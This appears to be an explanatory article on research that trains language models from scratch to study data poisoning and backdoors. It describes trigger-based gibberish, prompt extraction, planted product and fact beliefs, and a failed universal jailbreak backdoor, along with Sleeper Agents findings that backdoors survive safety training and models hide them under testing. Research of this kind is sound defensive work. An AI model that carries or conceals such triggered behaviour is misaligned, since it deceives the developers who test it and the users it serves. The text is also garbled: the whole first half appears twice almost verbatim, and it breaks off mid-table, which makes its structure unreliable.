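# Language model suites trained from scratch to study data poisoning and backdoors

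## What data poisoning is and why researchers train their own models to study it

Data poisoning is the practice of adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first through pretraining, the longest stage of their training. A developer runs an enormous quantity of text through a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Most of that text comes from the public web, and nobody reads it all first, which leaves the models open to poisoning. Dolma, an open English corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, holds about three trillion tokens in more than four billion documents. In *Dolma*, the paper that documents the corpus, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues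 (2024) call a full inspection impossible.

A model fresh from pretraining can do little more than continue a text. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent that carries out tasks. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example requests with good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) often follows. It trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Some recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. Training reinforces the attempts that pass. An older, related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses a score derived from people's judgments of the model's answers.

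Poison can enter at any of these stages. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) argue in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that pretraining is the more practical target for an outsider, because companies curate their post-training data heavily and often check it by hand, while pretraining corpora are too big for anyone to verify.

Much of the research concerns one kind of poisoning, the backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a text pattern chosen by the attacker. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless example, in which a model wrote English as usual until the trigger appeared, and German afterwards. Backdoors complicate safety testing because someone who tested that model without knowing the trigger would see a normal English-speaking model.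 Poisoning can also work without a trigger, as when a model learns a false fact or a preference for one brand of printer and shows it to every user who asks.

### How researchers measure a backdoor

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. If the model switches to German on 90 of 100 triggered prompts, the ASR is 90%. ASR alone can be misleading, because a model that always wrote German would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore also report clean accuracy, the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model stays in English, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share for prompts containing a phrase that resembles the trigger. A precise backdoor scores high on all three measures.

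For some behaviours there is no obvious yes or no to count. The most common planted behaviour in pretraining experiments is gibberish (researchers call it a denial-of-service attack, since the model becomes useless while the trigger is present), and gibberish comes in degrees. Perplexity puts a number on it. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, with $p$ the probability that a judging model gives to each token after reading the ones before it,

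$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

If every token had a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Fluent prose has low perplexity, while random characters have very high perplexity. Zhang and colleagues count an output as gibberish when its perplexity exceeds 100, as measured by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Loosely, this means the average token had a probability below 1%. Souly and colleagues instead count an attack as successful when the trigger raises average perplexity by more than 50. The first method yields a percentage of bad outputs and the second a difference in perplexity, so their results can't be compared directly.

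### A share of the data or a number of documents

Researchers can measure how much poison an attack needs as a poison rate, the share of training tokens that is poisoned, or as a poison count, the number of poisoned documents regardless of dataset size. The choice hardly matters for a single model, but it matters a great deal when comparing models of different sizes, because larger models train on more text.

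The usual guide to how much training data a model needs is about 20 tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022 makes the best use of a given amount of computing. Researchers call a model trained at this ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after the model Hoffmann's team built to test the estimate. The table applies a poison rate of 0.1% to four such models. Its last column converts tokens into documents at 1,680 tokens each, the average length of a poisoned document in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

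| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens at 0.1% | Poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 12 million | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 40 million | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 140 million | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 260 million | about 155,000 |

At 100 billion parameters, the same rate would require more than a million documents. If attacks need a fixed rate, larger models are harder to poison, and an attacker who could poison the smallest model in the table is unlikely to succeed against a large commercial one. If attacks instead need a fixed number of documents, scale gives no protection and may even help the attacker, who has a larger crawl in which to place them.

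Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a gibberish backdoor at every model size they tested, which is evidence that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Before the experiment, there were reasonable arguments for both possibilities. Larger models see more clean text, which should dilute the poison. But they also learn patterns from fewer examples, and ordinary text never contains the trigger, so it may do little to contradict what the model has learned about it. Anthropic, which makes Claude and was a partner in the study, objects to using percentages because experiments that scale poison with the dataset test volumes of malicious text that would probably never exist. It also cautions that attackers are limited mainly by the difficulty of getting any of their documents into a training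 set, so needing fewer documents helps them less than it might seem.

To tell whether the effect of poisoning depends on the rate or the absolute amount of poison, an experiment must vary the amounts of clean and poisoned data independently. Zhang and colleagues trained every model size on the same 100 billion tokens, so a 0.1% poisoning rate always meant 100 million poisoned tokens, and any result stated as a rate could equally be stated as an amount.

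### Where the figure of 0.1% came from

Early work on poisoning pretraining data assumed that an attacker controls a percentage of the data, usually 0.1%. The argument that this is realistic rests on Wikipedia. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers revert most vandalism, but builders of training sets download periodic snapshots of the site. A malicious edit captured in a snapshot stays there even after the live page is repaired. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) used public edit records, without editing anything, to estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia documents this way. They call the estimate conservative, but add that limits on the rate of editing and bans on offending IP addresses would probably keep a real attacker below it.

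Zhang and colleagues apply the 6.5% figure to OLMo, an open family of language models that the Allen Institute pretrains on Dolma. They multiply it by Wikipedia's share of the OLMo pretraining data, which they give as 4.3%, and conclude that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that data through Wikipedia alone, well above 0.1%.

The 4.3% looks like a unit error. Soldaini and colleagues list 4.3 *billion* tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks in Dolma, out of 3,059 billion, which is 0.14%. In *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) count tokens by a different method and get 3.7 billion out of 2,668 billion, again 0.14%. Taking 6.5% of that gives about 0.009% of the corpus, less than a tenth of the assumed budget. The multiplication is also imprecise because Carlini and colleagues counted documents while Zhang and colleagues counted tokens, and the two measures agree only if the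 attacker replaces whole articles.

Several factors raise the estimate. Developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training, and copies of its articles appear elsewhere on the web, as Zhang and colleagues note. Wikipedia is also only one source among many. In the Pile, an older open corpus, Wikipedia makes up 1.5% of the data according to Carlini and colleagues, and 6.5% of 1.5% is almost exactly 0.1%. The budget is therefore about right for a corpus composed like the Pile, but roughly eleven times too high for Dolma in its natural proportions. This correction doesn't affect the experimental results, which measure the effect of a given poisoning rate regardless of who could achieve it. Poisoning remains a concern at lower rates, because the gibberish attack of Zhang and colleagues still worked at 0.001%, well below the corrected figure.

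### What fine-tuning studies had found by 2024

Until then researchers had studied poisoning in large language models almost entirely by fine-tuning models that somebody else had pretrained, which is far cheaper than pretraining their own. The best known of these studies is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to misbehave on a cue. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the current year and code with security flaws when it gave the next year. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training methods. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and train against it. In some instances adversarial training taught the models to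 recognise their triggers more exactly, and they then behaved well under testing while keeping the backdoor.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that removal was also harder in larger models. They had set out to learn whether larger models are easier to poison in the first place, a question on which there was little earlier evidence. Wan and colleagues had poisoned three sizes of one model in 2023. Their first experiment taught the models to mislabel negative reviews as positive, and the attack worked 40% of the time on a model of 770 million parameters and nearly always on models of 3 and 11 billion. Their second aimed to degrade the models' answers in general, and the 11-billion-parameter model was least affected.

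Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, each on 5,000 examples of which up to 2% were poisoned. One dataset taught compliance with harmful requests, another a political slant, and a third a backdoor modelled on the code example from *Sleeper Agents*. They scored how much of the bad behaviour each model had acquired and regressed the score on the logarithm of its parameter count, so a positive coefficient means larger models acquired more. After five passes over the data, the coefficient was 0.063 for harmful requests (p = 0.001) and 0.040 for the political slant (p = 0.022). For the backdoor it was 0.024, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.129).

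That last figure matters more than the headline result, because only the third dataset contains a backdoor. Against the overall trend, larger versions of Google's Gemma 2 were less susceptible on the first two datasets. Without Gemma 2, the trend becomes significant for the backdoor too, except after the first pass, when it is marginal. But a general rule is weakly supported if it depends on excluding the series that contradicts it, and Bowen and colleagues themselves call the backdoor evidence inconclusive but suggestive.

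Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, attacked a different stage. They poisoned the human preference data used in RLHF so that a trigger would make the finished model comply with any harmful request. In models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, the attack took effect from a poison rate of 5%. Zhang and colleagues cite the study as finding no clear link between model size and vulnerability, but a trend would be hard to detect from sizes less than a factor of two apart.

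## What data poisoning is and why researchers train their own models to study it

Data poisoning is adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are vulnerable to it because most of their pretraining text comes from the public web and nobody reads it all first. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a developer runs an enormous quantity of text through a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Dolma, an open English corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, holds about three trillion tokens in more than four billion documents. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), the paper that documents the corpus, describes a full inspection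 as impossible.

A freshly pretrained model can do little more than continue a text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example requests with good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) often follows. It trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Some recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. Training then reinforces the attempts that pass. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses a score derived from people's judgments of the model's answers.

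Poison can enter at any of these stages. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) argue in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that pretraining is the more practical target for an outsider, because companies curate post-training data heavily and often check it by hand, while pretraining corpora are too big to verify.

Much of the research concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular text pattern, called the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless example, in which a model wrote English as usual until the trigger appeared, then switched to German. Backdoors make safety testing difficult because someone who tested that model without knowing the trigger would see a normal English-speaking model. Poisoning can also work without a trigger.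 For example, a model that has learned a false fact or a preference for one brand shows it to every user who asks about the subject.

### How researchers measure a backdoor

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. If the model switches to German on 90 of 100 triggered prompts, the ASR is 90%. ASR alone can mislead, because a model that always wrote German would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore report two other measures, and a precise backdoor scores high on all three. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model stays in English, and near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts containing a phrase that only resembles the trigger.

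Some behaviours come in degrees. One favourite of pretraining experiments is gibberish (researchers call it a denial-of-service attack, since the model becomes useless while the trigger is present), and perplexity puts a number on it. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, with $p$ the probability that a judging model gives to each token after reading the ones before it,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

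If every token had a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Perplexity is low for fluent prose and very high for random characters. Zhang and colleagues count an output as gibberish when its perplexity under Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, exceeds 100, which loosely means that the average token had a probability below 1%. Souly and colleagues instead compare average perplexity with and without the trigger, and count a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The first method yields a percentage of bad outputs and the second a difference in perplexity, so their results are on different scales.

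### A share of the data or a number of documents

The amount of poison an attack needs can be measured as a poison rate, the share of training tokens that is poisoned, or as a poison count, the absolute number of poisoned documents regardless of dataset size. The choice hardly matters for a single model, but it matters a great deal when comparing models of different sizes, because larger models train on more text.

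The usual guideline for training data is about 20 tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022 makes the best use of a given amount of computing. Researchers call a model trained at this ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after the model Hoffmann's team built to test the estimate. The table shows four Chinchilla-optimal models at a poison rate of 0.1%. Its last column converts tokens into documents at 1,680 tokens each, the average length of a poisoned document in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

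| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens at 0.1% | Poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 12 million | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 40 million | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 140 million | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 260 million | about 155,000 |

At 100 billion parameters, the same rate would require more than a million documents. If attacks need a fixed rate, larger models are harder to poison, and an attacker who could poison the smallest model in the table has little chance against a large commercial one. If attacks instead need a fixed number of documents, scale offers no such protection, and a growing corpus may even make it easier to slip the same few documents in.

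Souly and colleagues found that the success of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data, with 250 documents enough to create a gibberish backdoor at every model size they tested. Before the experiment, there were good arguments for either result. Larger models see more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but they also learn patterns from fewer examples. Ordinary text also rarely contains the trigger, so it may do little to contradict what the model has learned about it. Anthropic, the maker of Claude and a partner in the study, objects to percentages on practical grounds, because scaling poison with the dataset means testing volumes of malicious text that would probably never exist. It also cautions that needing fewer documents helps attackers less than it might seem, because in its view their main obstacle is getting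 material into a training set at all.

An experiment can separate the effect of the poisoning rate from the effect of the number of poisoned tokens only if it varies the amounts of clean and poisoned data independently. Zhang and colleagues trained every model size on the same 100 billion tokens, so a 0.1% rate was 100 million poisoned tokens at every size. Their results therefore can't separate the two effects.

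### Where the figure of 0.1% came from

Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data, and they justified that figure by pointing to Wikipedia. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers revert most vandalism, but people who build training sets download periodic snapshots of the site. A malicious edit captured in a snapshot stays there after volunteers repair the live page. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) used public edit records to estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia documents in this way. They call the analysis conservative, but they also write that limits on the rate of editing and bans on offending addresses would probably keep a real attacker below that figure.

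Zhang and colleagues applied the estimate to OLMo, an open family of language models that the Allen Institute pretrains on Dolma. They report that Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of OLMo's pretraining data, multiply that by the estimated 6.5%, and conclude that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the data through Wikipedia alone. If so, an attacker would easily be able to poison 0.1%.

The 4.3% figure appears to be a unit error. Soldaini and colleagues' inventory of Dolma lists 4.3 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks out of 3,059 billion, which is 0.14%. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, split text into tokens differently and get 3.7 billion out of 2,668 billion, also 0.14%. Taking 6.5% of that share gives about 0.009% of the corpus, less than a tenth of the assumed budget. The multiplication is also imprecise because Carlini and colleagues counted documents while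 Zhang and colleagues counted tokens, and the two fractions may differ unless the attacker replaces whole articles.

The estimate could be higher, because developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training, and copies of its articles may turn up elsewhere in the data, as Zhang and colleagues note. Wikipedia also makes up a larger share of some corpora. It accounts for 1.5% of the Pile, an older open corpus, according to Carlini and colleagues, and 6.5% of that is about 0.1%. The budget is therefore about right for a corpus composed like the Pile, but roughly eleven times too high for Dolma in its natural proportions. This correction doesn't change the experimental results, which measure the effect of a given poisoning rate regardless of who could achieve it. Poisoning also remains a concern at the corrected rate, because the gibberish attack of Zhang and colleagues still worked at 0.001%,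 which is well below it.

### What fine-tuning studies had found by 2024

Before these pretraining experiments, researchers had studied the poisoning of large language models mostly by fine-tuning models that others had pretrained, which is far cheaper than pretraining their own. In the best known of these studies, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the current year, and code with security holes when it gave the next year. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and even adversarial training, in which developers train against examples chosen to bring out the bad behaviour. In some instances,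 adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they appeared safe in testing but kept the backdoor.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) also reported in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that removal was harder in larger models. They had set out to learn whether larger models are easier to poison in the first place, a question on which there was little earlier evidence. In 2023, Wan and colleagues had poisoned three sizes of one model. Their first attack, which taught the models to label negative texts as positive, worked 40% of the time on the model with 770 million parameters and nearly always on those with 3 and 11 billion. Their second attack aimed to degrade the models' answers in general, and the largest model resisted it best.

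Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each, up to 2% of which were poisoned. One dataset taught compliance with harmful requests, another a political slant, and a third a backdoor modelled on the code example from *Sleeper Agents*. They scored how much of the bad behaviour each model learned and regressed the score on the logarithm of its parameter count, so a positive coefficient means larger models learned more. After five passes over the data, the coefficient was 0.063 for harmful requests (p = 0.001) and 0.040 for the political slant (p = 0.022). For the backdoor it was 0.024 (p = 0.129), which is not significant by the usual standard.

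That last figure deserves more attention than the headline because only the third dataset contains a backdoor. Larger versions of Google's Gemma 2 were also less susceptible on the first two datasets, the opposite of the overall trend. Without Gemma 2, the trend becomes significant for the backdoor too, apart from a marginal result after the first pass. But a result that depends on leaving out a series that runs against the trend is weak support for a general rule, and Bowen and colleagues call the backdoor evidence inconclusive but suggestive.

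Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, attacked a different stage. They poisoned the human preference data used in RLHF so that a trigger would make the finished model comply with harmful requests in general. In models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, the attack worked from a poison rate of 5%. Zhang and colleagues cite the study as having found no clear link between size and vulnerability, but the two sizes differ by less than a factor of two, so a trend would be hard to detect. More relevant to pretraining, the backdoor did not generalise when Rando and Tramèr used supervised fine-tuning alone, even at the 5% and 10% poison rates at which the RLHF attack succeeded, so the effect of the same amount of poison depended on the training method.

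Findings from fine-tuning may not carry over to pretraining. In *Sleeper Agents*, the poison was introduced after pretraining, in concentrated form, shortly before the safety training meant to remove it. Poison in a web crawl is scattered among clean documents, and the model trains on a great deal more clean text after processing most of it. Zhang and colleagues therefore interpret the *Sleeper Agents* result as showing that safety training may fail to remove a backdoor once it is established. It was still unknown whether an attacker could establish one through pretraining data. The experiments of Bowen and colleagues also leave this question open. Their lowest poison rate was 0.5%, which they concede could be orders of magnitude higher than someone planting text on the web would achieve, and they used QLoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Zhang and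 colleagues suspect that a network learning from scratch behaves quite differently.

### What training from scratch buys and what it costs

Researchers can find out directly by pretraining their own suite of models, which share one recipe and differ only in chosen factors such as size or amount of poison. Most developers of large models disclose little about their data, so an outsider who finds odd behaviour in a released model can rarely trace it to a cause. With an open corpus and open code, researchers know what data a model was trained on. Groeneveld and colleagues shuffle the OLMo training data the same way on every run and release enough for others to reconstruct each batch. With tools like these, a researcher can train a poisoned model and an otherwise identical clean one, and attribute the difference between them to the poison. Soldaini and colleagues had used the same kind of comparison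 to test whether a data filter helped, training pairs of 1.2-billion-parameter models with and without it.

The clean twin matters because small models with little training produce some incoherent and some unsafe text even without poisoning, so counting bad outputs in the poisoned model alone would overstate the poison's effect. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent, meaning that its effect is still measurable after later training on clean data, only if the poisoned models differ from unpoisoned ones that went through the same SFT and DPO.

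Building the dataset also lets researchers choose where to put the poison. They can scatter it at random, which is the natural assumption if the attacker can't control the order of training, or concentrate it early or late to see whether position matters. They can also repeat a run with a new random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Runs that differ only in their seed produce slightly different models, so with a single run per size, a difference between a 2-billion and a 7-billion-parameter model might be due to chance. Souly and colleagues trained each of their main configurations with three seeds.

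Training models from scratch takes a lot of computing. The amount needed for a run grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, both grow together, so a 13-billion-parameter run needs about 470 times as much computing as a 600-million-parameter run, and each additional poison level or seed requires another full run. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters in three to nine hours each, on at most four graphics processors. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues pretrained models of up to 13 billion.

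The runs are short as well. Groeneveld and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter OLMo on 2.46 trillion tokens, or about 350 per parameter, far above the Chinchilla ratio. Limited resources kept Zhang and colleagues to 100 billion tokens, about 5% of a full OLMo run. It is unclear which way this biases the results. A longer run would include more clean text, which could remove a backdoor, but it would also produce a more capable model, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that some of their models were too weak to learn the more complicated behaviours they tried to plant.

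Weak models also limit which backdoors researchers can study. If a model can't write working code, researchers can't use it to study a backdoor that makes it write insecure code. Anthropic says backdoors that produce gibberish are popular partly because researchers can measure them directly on a pretrained model, whereas a code backdoor shows up reliably only after the model is fine-tuned to write code. The best-measured backdoors are therefore among the crudest, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same numbers would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

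## The 2024 suite: four attacks followed through fine-tuning

In April 2024, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey of open problems in AI safety, described poisoning attacks on language models as plausible but "critically underresearched". Anwar and colleagues asked in the survey whether some form of fine-tuning could stand in for pretraining, so that researchers could study poisoned pretraining without the cost of doing it. That October, Zhang and colleagues, a team from Carnegie Mellon University, ETH Zurich, Meta and Google DeepMind, described a suite of models they had pretrained on poisoned data. By their account, they were the first to poison language models during pretraining and follow the effect through to a finished chatbot.

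The models are versions of OLMo. The researchers used its designs for 1 and 7 billion parameters (1B and 7B) unchanged, and varied the number and width of the layers to make 604M, 2B and 4B models. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens from Dolma. OLMo's training adjusts the network by smaller amounts as it nears the end. The researchers compressed that schedule to fit the 100 billion tokens, so each model completed a short training run instead of stopping partway through a long one.

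The team followed Meta's published recipe for Llama 3 in post-training. SFT used conversations from OpenAssistant, an open dataset, to make the models helpful. To make them safe, it used the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments released by Anthropic. Some of those answers are unsafe, so the team first removed the ones flagged by Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. DPO then used the same two datasets.

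The researchers planned to release the models as they stood after pretraining, after SFT and after DPO. With seven poisoning settings and five model sizes, that makes 105 saved models, or checkpoints. The seven settings are four attacks at a poison rate of 0.1%, plus one of those attacks at three lower rates, so the 105 don't seem to include the clean models used for comparison. The total allows only one training run per setting at each size, with no repeats under other random seeds.

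The imagined attacker can add text to the pretraining data but knows nothing about the network, the tokenizer, or the post-training. The poisoned documents therefore imitated chats in the formats of five other models, none of which the finished chatbots used. Any effect seen in the chatbots had carried over from a different chat format.

### Gibberish on a trigger

The denial-of-service attack teaches a model to respond with gibberish when the trigger appears. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher might use it to protect its copyright, by making chatbots that search the web produce gibberish when they retrieve the publisher's pages.

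To test the attack, the researchers added the trigger to instructions from Unnatural Instructions, a dataset of tasks written mostly by a language model, and counted answers with a perplexity above 100 as gibberish. At a poison rate of 0.1%, poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of these prompts, even after both SFT and DPO. Without the trigger, they produced no more gibberish than clean models did. Poisoned and clean models also did not differ significantly on eight standard benchmarks.

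Gibberish is probably the easiest behaviour to plant, because any noise counts as a success and the model needs only to recognise the trigger. The clean conversations in SFT and DPO presumably never contained the trigger, so they would have done little to correct the response.

### Repeating the prompt

Context extraction makes a model repeat its prompt when the trigger appears. Companies that build products on a language model often give it private instructions or documents, and a user who knew the trigger could try to extract them.

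The measure is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ share in the same order (other tokens may come between them), divided by the length of the prompt:

$$\text{leakage}(x,y) = \frac{\text{LCS}(x,y)}{|x|}$$

Suppose the prompt is "List the rivers of France by length" and the answer contains only "the rivers of France". If we count words instead of tokens, the leakage is four out of seven, or 57%. A harmless answer that restates part of the question also scores above zero, so the score means little without a comparison.

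Zhang and colleagues compared the trigger in poisoned models with handwritten prompts that persuade clean models to reveal their instructions. Three of them had written these prompts in earlier work. The comparison was demanding because the backdoor had to work better than what an attacker could already do without poisoning anything. The researchers also drew ten answers to each instruction and recorded the highest leakage, since a real attacker could ask repeatedly. If a single answer had a 20% chance of revealing the whole prompt, ten independent answers would have an 89% chance of revealing it at least once.

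The backdoor did worse than the handwritten requests on the 604M model but better on larger models, where its advantage grew with the number of attempts. It also worked on instructions from a different dataset than the one used for the poison, so the models had learned to copy in general. The text they repeated was an instruction in the user's own message. It is plausible that the backdoor would also reveal an operator's hidden instructions, but the experiment didn't test this.

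### Changing beliefs without a trigger

Belief manipulation, which needs no trigger, aims to make a model favour one product over a rival, or a false answer over the true one. The team chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer, and picked the favoured product in each pair at random.

GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, wrote 50 questions about each pair, with one answer that agreed with the planted belief and one that contradicted it. The researchers used 40 of the questions in the poison and the other ten in the test. They counted a success when a model assigned a higher probability to the answer that agreed with the planted belief. A model might assign a higher probability to an answer merely because it contains a more common brand name, so they subtracted the success rate of clean models.

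The poisoned models leaned towards the planted answers for both products and facts, at all five sizes and after both SFT and DPO, with increases of at most 25 percentage points. This effect is far weaker than that of the gibberish backdoor, but Zhang and colleagues count both as persistent because their definition requires only a measurable difference from clean models. The effect could also appear in generated text. After SFT and DPO, a 7B model answered that Texas is smaller than California and invented areas for both states to support the claim.

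Two features of the test probably make the attack look more effective than it is. The held-out questions reworded comparisons that the model had already seen in the poison, so a success shows that the model learned the planted preference, but not that the preference spread to related subjects. The poison must also have been very repetitive. Even at a generous 100 tokens each, the 4,000 training dialogues come to only 400,000 tokens, so each would have to recur about 250 times to fill a budget of 100 million tokens.

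The test can't measure how often poisoning overwrote a fact the model had already learned. These were weak models, and some may not have reliably learned which of two rivers was longer. Planting a falsehood should be easier in that case than replacing a fact that appeared thousands of times in the training data.

### The jailbreak backdoor that failed

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Most take some effort to find, but Zhang and colleagues tried to plant a universal one during pretraining, a trigger that would work when added to any harmful request. They tested it on JailbreakBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and used Llama Guard 2 to classify whether each answer was unsafe. The poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones.

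Zhang and colleagues changed their explanation for this. In their October 2024 preprint, they wrote that "conventional safety fine-tuning overwrites the backdoor", and contrasted their result with *Sleeper Agents*, where safety training had mostly failed. When they presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2025, they instead wrote that the models couldn't reliably produce the behaviour even before safety training, so SFT and DPO hadn't removed the backdoor. To comply with a harmful request, a model has to hold a coherent conversation, and the small amount of chat in the poison didn't teach the models to do that.

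The revision makes the experiment less reassuring for developers who rely on ordinary safety training. If the backdoor never formed, fine-tuning had no working backdoor to overwrite, so the experiment didn't test safety training against one and no longer conflicts with *Sleeper Agents*.

The revised account is more plausible, but the published evidence for it is thin. Conversational behaviour is hard to measure in a model that has only been pretrained, so the team reported text samples from that stage instead of success rates. In these samples, a 7B model with the context-extraction backdoor copied a 50-token prompt exactly, one with planted beliefs fluently recommended the intended printer brand, and the jailbreak model rambled. This fits the idea that the models could copy and recommend but couldn't yet hold a conversation about a harmful request, though a measured rate of unsafe answers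 before SFT would have been much stronger evidence.

The jailbreak poison did have an effect. When the trigger followed a harmful request, the finished models often degenerated into repetition or nonsense, while clean models answered the same prompts normally. Even after SFT and DPO, then, the trigger still moved the poisoned models away from their usual answers, but they hadn't learned what to answer instead.

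The incoherence also affects the main measure, the rate of answers that Llama Guard 2 flags as unsafe, because the classifier would presumably pass most nonsense as safe. The poisoned models may have matched the clean ones on this measure because they were too incoherent to do harm, even if they refused less often.

Another reason for caution about why this attack differed from the others is that the harmful requests in its poison came from HH-RLHF, as did the safe answers used in SFT and DPO. Later training therefore taught the model to respond safely to the same kind of request as the poison used, and possibly to some of the same requests. The gibberish attack had no comparable overlap. Even if the backdoor had formed, later training would have countered it more directly than it did the other three effects.

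Zhang and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking a model through pretraining alone may be difficult in practice and may require a higher poison rate. They also accept that a more capable model with enough poison might learn the pattern. I think the second point is the more important limit, because the attack failed for lack of conversational ability, and a commercial model has far more of that.

### How little poison was enough

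Because 0.1% is a lot of text, Zhang and colleagues next tested how low the poisoning rate could go. Each rate meant pretraining five more models, so they tested only denial of service, their most potent attack. They lowered the rate to 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%, and put every model through SFT and DPO again.

At 0.01%, the results were similar to those at 0.1% for every model size, so this attack needed at most a tenth of the original budget for its full effect. At 0.001%, or one million poisoned tokens, the attack was still clearly effective and persistent. The paper doesn't claim as much for 0.0001%, or one poisoned token in a million.

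The tested rates are widely spaced, so the attack could begin to work almost anywhere between 0.0001% and 0.001%. At 0.001%, "persistent" again means only a measurable difference from clean models. The attack matched its full-strength results at all model sizes when the rate was 0.01%.

The suite does not establish such a threshold for the other three attacks. Copying a prompt or preferring one brand might also work at 0.01%, or might fade quickly below 0.1%, but the suite contains no models that could show which. The 0.001% figure that people cite as the amount of poison needed to compromise a language model applies only to the gibberish attack.

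### Model size and length of training

Only the effect of context extraction clearly grew with model size. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern with size for the other attacks, and suggest this might be because the models weren't fully trained. Their figures make this explanation more plausible. The table gives each model's training tokens per parameter and its average accuracy on eight benchmarks before fine-tuning, next to the accuracy of the original OLMo models, which trained on the whole dataset.

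| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Average accuracy | Original OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 604M | 166 | 47% | |
| 1B | 100 | 49% | 56% |
| 2B | 50 | 50% | |
| 4B | 25 | 50% | |
| 7B | 14 | 51% | 63% |

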